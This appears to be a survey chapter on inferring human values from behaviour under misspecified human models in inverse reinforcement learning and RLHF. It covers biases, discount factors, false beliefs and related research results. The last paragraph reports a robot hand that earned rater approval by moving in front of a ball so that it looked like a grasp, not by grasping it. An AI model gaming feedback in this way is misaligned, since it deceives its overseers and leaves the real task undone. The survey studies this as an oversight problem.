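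An observer who is wrong about what a person knows can misread their preferences in the same way. Someone who wants a drink walks to a café, unaware that it has closed. An observer who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

Long-term plans make it hard to infer what people value from what they do, because most of the steps in a plan may be unpleasant. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program based on the false theory that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that models the person's goal correctly could be right every day, but a few small mistakes about how the plan works would make its predictions worse than the first program's. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first program will wrongly predict that the person keeps doing the boring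 task.

Steinhardt and Evans doubt that the details of someone's behaviour will always favour the correct theory in the end, though they consider it reasonable to expect this, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure. In language modelling, for example, researchers wrongly expected programs that used the tree structure of grammar to predict the next word better than programs that treated a sentence as a simple sequence.

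A bias can mislead an observer just as a hidden plan can. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman with nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, who puts it off until the last day. They gave her choices to a program that modelled her as rational apart from noise. After six days of waiting, the program assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the program treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its original value. A second program, which allowed that she might overvalue the near term, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

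Sometimes a false theory keeps making correct predictions even when circumstances change. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to start again anyway. An observer who thinks Bob values smoking will predict his behaviour correctly across many situations. Steinhardt and Evans argue that he may not value it at all, and that a machine helping him should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. People judge this from their experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

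Some researchers propose relying on the choices people make after reflecting at length, consulting experts or trying out the options. Predicting those choices would be enough to learn what someone values. But it is itself a normative assumption that reflection brings people closer to their values. Bob might think about smoking for a year and still deny that it harms him.

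## How wrong the human model may be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so anyone who uses one to measure what people want is assuming that people's departures from the model barely change the inferred reward function (the negligibility reading). Several groups have tested this assumption mathematically by working out how far behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred reward function goes badly wrong.

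### Two standards for the inferred reward function

Skalse and Abate start with an observer who has unlimited data. A person has a true reward function R*, and some rule g turns it into behaviour. The observer assumes a different rule, f, and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same behaviour under f:

f(R′) = g(R*)

They call f robust to g if R′ is equivalent to R* whatever R* is. To exclude odd cases, they also require that the observer get an answer equivalent to R* when f is correct, and that the person never do anything f treats as impossible.

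Different reward functions often lead to the same behaviour, so Skalse and Abate judge whether two reward functions are equivalent by how they rank policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. By their weaker standard, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. By their stronger standard, the two must also rank all the other policies in the same order.

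The weaker standard is enough for a machine that can always carry out the best policy. Suppose someone always cycles to work, and a machine that assumes she acts optimally infers that she likes cycling best. That is enough information while she can cycle. If her bicycle breaks, the machine needs the rest of her ranking to choose between a bus and a taxi for her.

### What the standard models tolerate

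Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors each of the three standard human models can survive.

| Assumed model | Observer finds the optimal policies if | Observer finds the full ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person's likeliest actions are always the best ones | The model is right, or only β is wrong |
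| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition is known | The model is right, or only the weight α is wrong |

An observer who assumes that a person acts optimally treats the person's observed actions as a complete list of the best ones in each situation. If the list is wrong for even one situation, the inferred reward function is wrong too.

Boltzmann rationality does much better by the weaker standard. The person doesn't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as every action is possible and the best actions are always the most likely. But even a mild habit can break this condition. The person who takes the worse option by default one time in ten, and otherwise follows Boltzmann's rule with β = 1, picks the better option more than half the time only if it is worth at least 0.22 more. An observer who doesn't know about the habit will identify the better option correctly when the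 gap is larger than 0.22 and incorrectly when it is smaller. Since the definition requires a correct answer for every possible reward function, Boltzmann rationality is not robust to this habit, although the observer may usually be right.

Assuming one standard model when a person follows another can also lead to wrong conclusions about their values. Suppose someone can choose between a cinema showing one film worth 1 to them and a cinema showing three films worth 0.9 each. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses the first cinema 52% of the time, because it has the best film. Someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with α = 1, chooses the second 73% of the time, because it leaves more options open. An observer who assumes the latter person is Boltzmann-rational would conclude that they value the second cinema's films more highly, by 1.

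By the stronger standard, Boltzmann rationality tolerates only a wrong β. Suppose someone's true β is 2 and one option is worth 1 more to them than another, so they pick it 88% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 2. All the other gaps double as well, so the options stay in the same order. The doubling matters only if a machine compares these gaps with something on a different scale, such as another person's preferences.

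This works only if β is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose a woman's β is 2 when she chooses a route to work and 1 when she chooses lunch. Getting the better route is worth 1 more to her than getting the worse one, and getting the better lunch is worth 1.5 more. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both choices infers a gap of 2 for the route and 1.5 for lunch. If a machine using these estimates can secure only one of the two for her, it will pick the better route, though she would rather have the better lunch. RLHF normally uses a single β for all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it, so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. Engineers who do this need a way to identify those comparisons.

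Other models besides Boltzmann's formula also tolerate errors of scale, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If behaviour changes smoothly with preferences, then as all of a person's preferences get steadily weaker, their behaviour must approach that of someone who has no preferences. If the strength of preferences made no difference along the way, everyone would already behave like that indifferent person. So in any useful model of this kind, behaviour has to depend on how strong the preferences are. An observer who misjudges that dependence would naturally get the scale of the preferences wrong but their ranking right.

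### A wrong discount factor

A discount factor is the proportion of a reward's value that remains when the reward comes one step later. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 will take 6 now over 10 at the next step, because 10 × 0.5 is 5. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer that the later reward is worth less than about 6.7, because 6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6.7.

Suppose a machine that relies on this estimate has to choose between giving the person that reward immediately and giving them something it correctly estimates to be worth 7. It will choose the second option, although the person would prefer the reward, which is worth 10 to them.

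An engineer who only wants the machine to repeat the person's choice may never notice the mistake. If the machine plans with the same factor of 0.9, it will take the 6 now, as the person did, because the error in the reward cancels the error in the discount factor.

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the weaker standard, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, so the result surprised Skalse and Abate, but they presumed that a nearly correct factor would lead to a nearly correct reward function. It does in the example above, where an observer who assumed 0.51 instead of 0.5 would infer that the later reward is worth less than 11.8, when the correct limit is 12.

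*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) tests that presumption in general, using a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. The measure removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, then scales both reward functions to the same size and compares them. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that a machine acting on one reward function will not do badly by the other, and a large distance means that in some case it will.

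By this measure, their presumption was wrong, because however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred answer is off by about 0.5 or more for some reward functions.

Some payments and charges cancel out and leave behaviour unchanged, but with discounting they cancel at only one discount factor. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 900 for arriving at the office and loses 1,000 for leaving one step later. The later loss counts as 900 on arrival, so the two cancel, and the person behaves like someone who gets no payments. At a factor of 0.91, the loss would count as 910, and going to the office would mean a net loss of 10. An observer who assumes 0.91 sees the same behaviour from both people and must infer the same thing about both, so the observer will be wrong about at least one. Using a more accurate discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because larger payments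 can produce an error of the same size.

Few people have such strange preferences, and the proof works only because it allows payments of any size. If the observer knew that no payment in such a scheme exceeded 10, the mismatch between 0.9 and 0.91 could cause a loss of at most about 0.1, which is small compared with preferences of strength 1 or more. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. In their first paper they note that a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one step in the environment carries any reward. But it is hard to make sure that the person's real reward function is still among those allowed.

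### Wrong beliefs about what actions lead to

The driver on the coast road misjudges how long each route takes, but the observer assumes that she knows. Skalse and Abate prove that an error like the observer's, however small, can be as harmful as a wrong discount factor.

A robot on a square grid illustrates this. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to move right is equally likely to end up one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The same happens in the other directions. The example uses two reward functions.

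| Where the robot ends up | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up and right | 1 | 3 |
| Down and right | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to move right earns 1 on average under both reward functions. With matching values for the other directions, the two lead to exactly the same behaviour there. On a dry floor, a robot that tries to move right always ends up directly to the right, which earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second, so the two are exact opposites. An observer who watches a robot on the slippery floor and mistakenly believes the floor is dry will infer the same reward function whichever of the two the robot has, and that inferred function cannot be close to both.

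Even an observer who knows that the floor is slippery can't tell which of the two reward functions the robot has, so they can't predict what it would do on a dry floor. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, even if the human model is correct, a reward function learned in one environment may reward the opposite of what the person wants in another, even when the two environments differ in only one place. An observer who saw the robot take a single step on a dry floor could tell which reward function it has.

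### Small errors in predicting behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model of a human can predict behaviour almost perfectly without leading to an almost correct reward function.

The argument relies on people with very weak preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 and β = 1, they choose tea 50.25% of the time. Someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point in behaviour is enough to reverse the inferred preference. With even weaker preferences, the change needed can be arbitrarily small.

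By itself this is not very worrying, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, because a machine does little harm by getting a faint preference wrong. They considered excluding reward functions that are close to zero. But this doesn't help if "close to zero" refers to the size of the numbers, because adding large rewards and penalties that cancel out makes the numbers large while the person still barely prefers tea. Excluding such cases requires an assumption about how much the person cares once all the cancelling rewards and penalties have been removed.

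Skalse and Abate also give an exact condition for when a wrong model is safe. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer nearly the right reward function if the person always behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person with nearly the same preferences. The person who sometimes takes the default does not meet this condition, because when the better option is only slightly better, they behave like someone who prefers the worse one.

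### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They treat the reward function as a formula with unknown numbers, called parameters, and study how far the inferred parameters are from the true ones.

If actions can vary continuously, like the setting of a dial, then for any human model and any set of observations there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose parameters the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters.

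In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a setting between 0 and 1, and a single parameter determines whether they like low or high settings. This person likes low settings, but greatly overvalues a tiny range at the top. The range is so narrow that the person rarely chooses from it, so the observer's model of the person is almost perfect. But if the observer's only observation comes from that range, the observer will wrongly conclude that the person likes high settings. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide exactly with the observations.

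They then prove that under certain conditions the error stays in proportion:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they match. Here it compares the person's actions with the model's predictions given the person's true reward function, averaged over the situations the person encounters. For example, if the model predicts that someone will pick the better of two options 73% of the time and they actually do so 66% of the time, the divergence is about 0.013.

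The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least c. Hong and colleagues' rough explanation is that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. But Hong and colleagues also found a simple counterexample, a grid of nine squares in which moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

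The condition is stricter than the chocolate example suggests. Suppose a person chooses between two options under Boltzmann's rule with β = 1, and the unknown parameter is the gap in worth between them. As the gap grows, the person picks the better option almost every time and the probability curve flattens, so the guarantee is weakest for strong preferences. The multiplier 2/c is at least 10 if gaps can be as large as 1, at least 300 if they can reach 5, and at least 44,000 if they can reach 10.

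Some ordinary habits break the condition. The person who takes the worse option by default one time in ten will choose it at least 10% of the time, however bad it gets. The curve for that option therefore levels off, and it starts to bend the wrong way once the gap exceeds about 1.15. The bound then no longer applies, even though improving the better option never makes this person like the worse one more. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

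They also derive limits on the divergence for two biases. If a person's discount factor differs from the one the observer assumes, the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / ((1 − first factor)(1 − second factor))

They prove a similar limit for people with false beliefs about the results of their actions. In both cases, halving the mistake roughly halves the limit, but the limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the limit is 4.4, more than 300 times the divergence in the example of 73% and 66%.

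### The gridworld and Lunar Lander tests

Because the theory guarantees so little about the size of the error, Hong and colleagues measured it in simulations. In the first set, a simulated person moves around an 8-by-4 grid. Reaching the goal is worth 3, a value the observer doesn't know. A nearer stopping place is worth 1, and lava traps anyone who steps in it. Moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time.

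Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal even when stopping early was better. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer reward. The observer assumed they were all noisily optimal. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with their bias in three layouts, but small departures from the human model led only to small errors.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to work out where the pad was from the player's steering. Hong and colleagues got similar results with simulated players who misjudged the power of the engines and with others who were still learning the game.

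Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human behaviour. Their human model was a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. As they increased the share of the human policy, the observer's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a very large error in the estimate.

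These results are encouraging, but the task was easy. The observer knew everything about the reward function except one number. The human models also improved in an unusually convenient way, since each contained a larger share of the correct answer than the last. Researchers who add present bias to a model but still leave out false beliefs cannot be sure they are moving straight towards the truth.

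### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

Skalse and Abate call their results a serious challenge to using IRL to learn people's preferences, while Hong and colleagues conclude that better human models will lead to better reward functions. The proofs don't contradict each other, because the two groups made different assumptions and measured different things.

Skalse and Abate's first paper counts any change in the optimal policies or the ranking as a failure, whereas Hong and colleagues measure the size of the error. This difference explains some of the disagreement, but Skalse and Abate's later paper also measures the size of the error and reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion.

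A more important difference is that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the parameters directly. Skalse and Abate object that this can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the parameters enormously but doesn't change the ranking of policies. If someone's preferences are very weak, reversing them all barely changes the parameters but reverses the ranking.

Hong and colleagues settled for showing that the parameters of the reward function are nearly right, because nobody can guarantee that a machine will perform well without knowing where it will operate. People infer a reward function, instead of just copying behaviour, so that they can use it in new environments, and for any small error in the function there may be some environment that magnifies it.

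They also assume that the data point to a single reward function. This rules out the cancelling payments and the two opposite reward functions on the slippery floor, on which Skalse and Abate's strongest results depend. Skalse and Abate reply that the assumption is false in most real cases. Their own test requires a human model to work for every possible reward function, so a model fails if there is one bizarre counterexample. They suggest a less demanding test, in which the model only has to work for a set of reward functions that very probably includes the true one.

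So how much the observer knows in advance matters a great deal. If a robot has to learn only where someone wants to land, or how much they value reaching a goal, the list of possible reward functions is short and contains nothing strange. Small errors in the human model are then likely to have negligible effects. If a machine has to learn what someone cares about in general, nobody can write a list that is short enough to exclude the counterexamples and still certain to include the person's actual values.

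### Guarantees for human feedback

More recent work applies similar analysis to RLHF. Researchers call its usual human model, Boltzmann's rule applied to pairs of answers, the Bradley–Terry model.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers how many comparisons engineers need. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and engineers choose pairs of answers at random, the number grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of answers. With any departure from the model, however small, it grows roughly as n². For 500 answers, ignoring the other factors in the formulas, the number rises from about 3,100 to 250,000. Engineers can avoid this jump by choosing pairs carefully, if they know how large the departure is. The error here mainly increases the amount of data needed, and engineers can at least notice when they are running short.

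Other results bound the harm by the size of the error. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers raters who misjudge what the AI system can do. For example, a rater may think a step is good because they wrongly expect the system to follow it up well. If this makes the rater wrong about the value of one action by δ, and the feedback is otherwise free of noise, the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is ten times δ. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) covers systems that learn from several imperfect sources of feedback. If the sources' total departure from the assumed model stays within a fixed budget, a known formula limits how fast the loss grows with the budget, the number of sources and the length of training.

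These two guarantees concern how well a system performs at the task it was trained on. To use either one, engineers also need to know roughly how wrong their raters are. They can find out by testing the raters when somebody can check the judgements, such as whether a program runs. They can't do this for judgements about what is worth wanting, because they don't already know the right answers, which is why they asked the raters.

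### People who are still learning

All these results assume that the way a person chooses stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still finding out what they like, such as the viewer trying out film genres. They consider two kinds of learner.

One kind eventually does almost as well as if they had known the best option from the start, in that the average amount they lose per choice by not taking it shrinks towards zero. For example, if their total loss after T choices is at most √T, they have lost at most 0.1 per choice after 100 choices and at most 0.01 per choice after 10,000.

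An observer who simply assumes that whatever such a learner did last is the best option will have a total loss at most 1 more than the learner's. But the observer cannot learn how much the learner likes anything else. A viewer who watches only thrillers may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may like all genres equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably do better, however long it observes the learner.

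The other kind of learner chooses by Boltzmann's rule, using estimates of their own preferences that become more accurate over time. An observer can recover the strength of these preferences by counting how often the learner chooses each option and applying Boltzmann's rule in reverse, because the early mistakes gradually stop mattering. Suppose a viewer values thrillers 1 unit more than comedies, and her β is 1. She picks her first 100 films at random, and after that she knows her own tastes and picks thrillers 73% of the time. An observer who counts all her choices will infer a gap of about 0 after 100 films, 0.89 after 1,000, and 0.99 after 10,000.

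This works only if the observer knows β and the viewer's mistakes about her own tastes fade. It also works slowly for options people rarely choose, because the guarantee weakens as the probability of the least popular option falls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect knowledge of what each option is worth, which real people don't have. It is still an open problem whether an observer can closely match the choice probabilities of a learner like the viewer, rather than the rewards behind them.

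The better people are at learning what they like, the harder it is for a machine designed to help them to infer their preferences. A streaming service can keep offering thrillers to a viewer who has permanently settled on them, but if it runs out, her viewing history gives it no basis for choosing between a comedy and a horror film.

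## Experiments with truer and cruder models of people

Physicists can measure whether adding friction improves a model, but to test whether a more realistic model of a person infers their values more accurately, a researcher would have to know what the person really wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, considered asking people to report their reward functions. But the reports may be biased too, and a researcher who misjudged that bias would never find out. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people and chose their reward functions. Other researchers have asked human judges what someone wants, paid people to pursue a set goal, or used questions with correct answers.

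### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs when it infers preferences. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

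Hyperbolic discounting can explain both walks. The program's model divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5, the café meal is worth 10, and k = 1. At the start, the shop is three steps away and the café five, so the doughnut is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the meal 10/6 = 1.67. Alice heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth its full 5 and the meal, still two steps away, only 3.3, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but foresees this and takes a detour. The detour is six steps long, which makes the meal worth 10/7 = 1.43 at the start, still more than the doughnut's 1.25.

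The program was then given the choices of someone who ate at the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A program that did not model hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person prefers doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

To check the answer, Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) also thought the person preferred the café. That is close to an even split, and the judges could not look up the right answer either. The result shows that a truer model can reverse a conclusion about what someone wants, but it is weak evidence that the new conclusion is correct. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement.

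They also asked people to explain single walks without telling them what the walker knew. People mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One possible false belief was that Beth was heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed. The program ranked these explanations above temptation too, so adding more possible biases left it less certain about what Beth wanted.

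### When a known bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues found that some biases make a person's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the observer knows about the bias. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic, and an observer who knows how far ahead she plans has to work out which of four reward functions she has. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two other cars however much she cares about speed, so the observer learns almost nothing about that from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges.

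| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent to guessing among |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 2.0 reward functions |
| 5 | 0.82 | 2.3 reward functions |
| 7 | 1.38 | 4.0 reward functions |

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true answer, averaged over cases. The observer was left with all four possibilities after watching the most far-sighted driver, and effectively two after watching the most short-sighted one.

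Chan and colleagues also created 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions each, and simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, Boltzmann's random errors, and overestimating one's control over events. At its best setting, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. At other settings, especially extreme ones, many revealed less. Random errors help because they show how strong a preference is.

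When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality regardless of the actual bias, the results were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour. This is possible because log loss heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer. An observer who assigns equal probability to four reward functions has a log loss of 1.39, but one who is nearly sure of a wrong one and assigns the true one a probability of only 1% has a log loss of 4.6.

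Suppose a woman considers only what she can reach in four steps. She goes to a small prize three steps away, though a much larger one is six steps away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality thinks she weighed both, and concludes that the distant prize can't be worth much more to her. An observer who knows she is short-sighted correctly infers nothing about the distant prize.

In many cases it was enough for the observer to assume the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. An observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future heavily, also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. These results are averages over a small set of simple reward functions, so they don't contradict the extreme cases that Skalse and Abate constructed. But they depend on each simulated person having a single bias, whereas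 real people have several at once.

### Learning the bias from data

Guessing the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take. A machine that blames hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

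Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated demonstrators who moved around a 14-by-14 grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased, and each also had a noisy version that made random errors. A neural network learned how a demonstrator turns a reward function into behaviour, and the researchers then used it to infer reward functions from behaviour.

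Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two, one at a time. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 tasks for which they supplied the demonstrator's reward function. In the other, they started with a model of the demonstrator as optimal, then adjusted it to fit the behaviour. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward a machine would collect by acting on the inferred reward function. The table averages their results over the six demonstrators of each type.

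| How the program models the demonstrator | Demonstrator makes no random errors | Demonstrator makes random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from optimality and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% |

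Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network that only approximates planning. The first column supports this conclusion, since the exact calculation did better than either kind of learning for all six of these demonstrators, even though five were biased and it made no allowance for bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works here because a biased demonstrator usually still ends up at the best square, and the machine only needs to identify that square.

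The result reverses in the second column, where the demonstrators also made random errors and the exact calculation collected about half as much as the learned models. An exact calculation that allowed for random errors might have beaten the learned models, but the comparison did not include one. The network was also a 2016 design, so the size of the loss from approximate planning is weak evidence of what current networks could do.

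Another result depends less on the technology. When the researchers left out the initial assumption of optimality and gave the network no known rewards, the machine collected 2.6% of the maximum reward with one training method and −3.9% with another, so in the second case it did more harm than good. The network still predicted behaviour about as well as before. It could replace the assumption of rationality with something more accurate only if it started from that assumption or had been given people's rewards in thousands of other tasks.

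### Errors that are safe in one direction

People sometimes act differently because they know a machine is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot should assume that a person is trying to teach it. In their example, the robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. The person can reach her destination equally quickly by either route.

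If she doesn't mind the grass and isn't thinking about the robot, she takes each route half the time. If she doesn't mind the grass and is teaching, she walks on it to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out thinking that the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. It lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third if it takes her behaviour literally, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching.

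If she was in fact teaching, the literal robot is right about the grass but only two-thirds sure, because it misses some of the evidence in her choice. If she just happened to take the pavement, the other robot may be certain of something false, because it sees evidence in her choice that isn't there.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds in any game where the robot and the person share a goal. By definition, a person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as a person who doesn't teach. A person who doesn't teach does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that wrongly assumes teaching, because a robot does best when its assumption is correct. So when each robot is wrong about the person, the literal robot does at least as well as the other.

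They then used data from 60 people who moved around a grid for money. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. As the proof predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they weren't was the worse mistake. But the literal robot also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant.

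Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the model of a teacher than the model of a non-teacher. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the robot that assumed teaching was still the more accurate of the two in the simulation, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

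An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the plain, cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. If the robot instead assumes that a shopper who compared both packets saw only one, it will learn nothing from her purchase.

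The effects are less obvious with longer lists of options, so Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid with lava on it. The table gives the average loss for a robot with the wrong list, compared with a robot with the right one. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2. A negative loss means that the robot with the wrong list happened to do better.

| Could the person take the best route of all? | The robot's mistake about her options | Average loss |
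|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some that she had | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some that she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some that she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove why the two 0.04s are equal and opposite. If a person would choose the same route from either of two lists, swapping which list is true and which is assumed turns any loss into an equal gain. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average is zero, although the mistake may still cause a loss in a particular case.

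The large losses came from cases where the robot thought the person had turned down something better. Suppose a driver can use only two slow roads, with tolls of $5 and $6, and she takes the cheaper one. A robot that thinks her options were the $5 road and a fast, free one will conclude that she likes tolls and delays, because she seems to have picked the worse road. If the robot also knows about the $6 road, its conclusion will be weaker, since she did avoid the higher toll. In the simulations, a few cases like the first, with losses as high as 24.7, accounted for most of the average loss of 2.06. The median loss was zero in every row.

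Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people had many options. This would reduce the most extreme errors, but their own examples show its limits. In one, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, so she never thought of a safe route that ends elsewhere. The robot assumed that she had rejected that route, and lost 0.67 as a result. Adding an option protects the robot if the person considered it and turned it down, but misleads it if she never thought of that option.

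### Doubting particular judgements

Recent work has more often tried to identify which of a person's choices to trust than to write down a complete list of biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this for raters who compare a chatbot's answers. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then gives that comparison its own β:

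β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice the judge rates as 10% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.98. A choice rated as 90% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.02, so it has almost no influence.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke biases. In a famous example, most people who read that Linda was a student activist say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, the chatbot gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with the same β for every comparison lowered that to 1.8%, while adjusting β for each comparison raised it to 67.6%. Other fixed values of β did just as badly, as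 expected if a uniform β changes only the scale of the inferred preferences.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised biased answers. For 21 types of bias, it recognised them more than 85% of the time, and accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For four types, its verdicts were close to chance, and accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types for which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. All this was possible because the questions have correct answers. When raters compare two answers about how to live, a judge that discounts some of their choices is deciding for them what they ought to prefer, and the paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism.

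Another option is to ask the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee. She carefully keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close the robot comes to her. A standard program might infer that she doesn't mind it being close. Their program keeps what it learned about the laptop but treats her preference about the robot's distance from her as unknown. It then shows her two routes that differ in that distance and tells her to concentrate on it.

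In simulations with only a few questions, this approach did up to 30.8% better than a standard way of choosing what to ask. The simulated people neglected features in the way the program assumed, so the user study is better evidence. In that study, the program's more cautious starting point and its explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward function. Merker and colleagues don't need to know why someone neglected a feature, only that her demonstrations are poor evidence about it.

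Raters can also be wrong about what an AI system did. In an early experiment, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but only moved in front of it. On video this looked like a grasp, and the raters approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. The robot would then learn that people want it to grasp the ball rather than move its hand in front of the ball.

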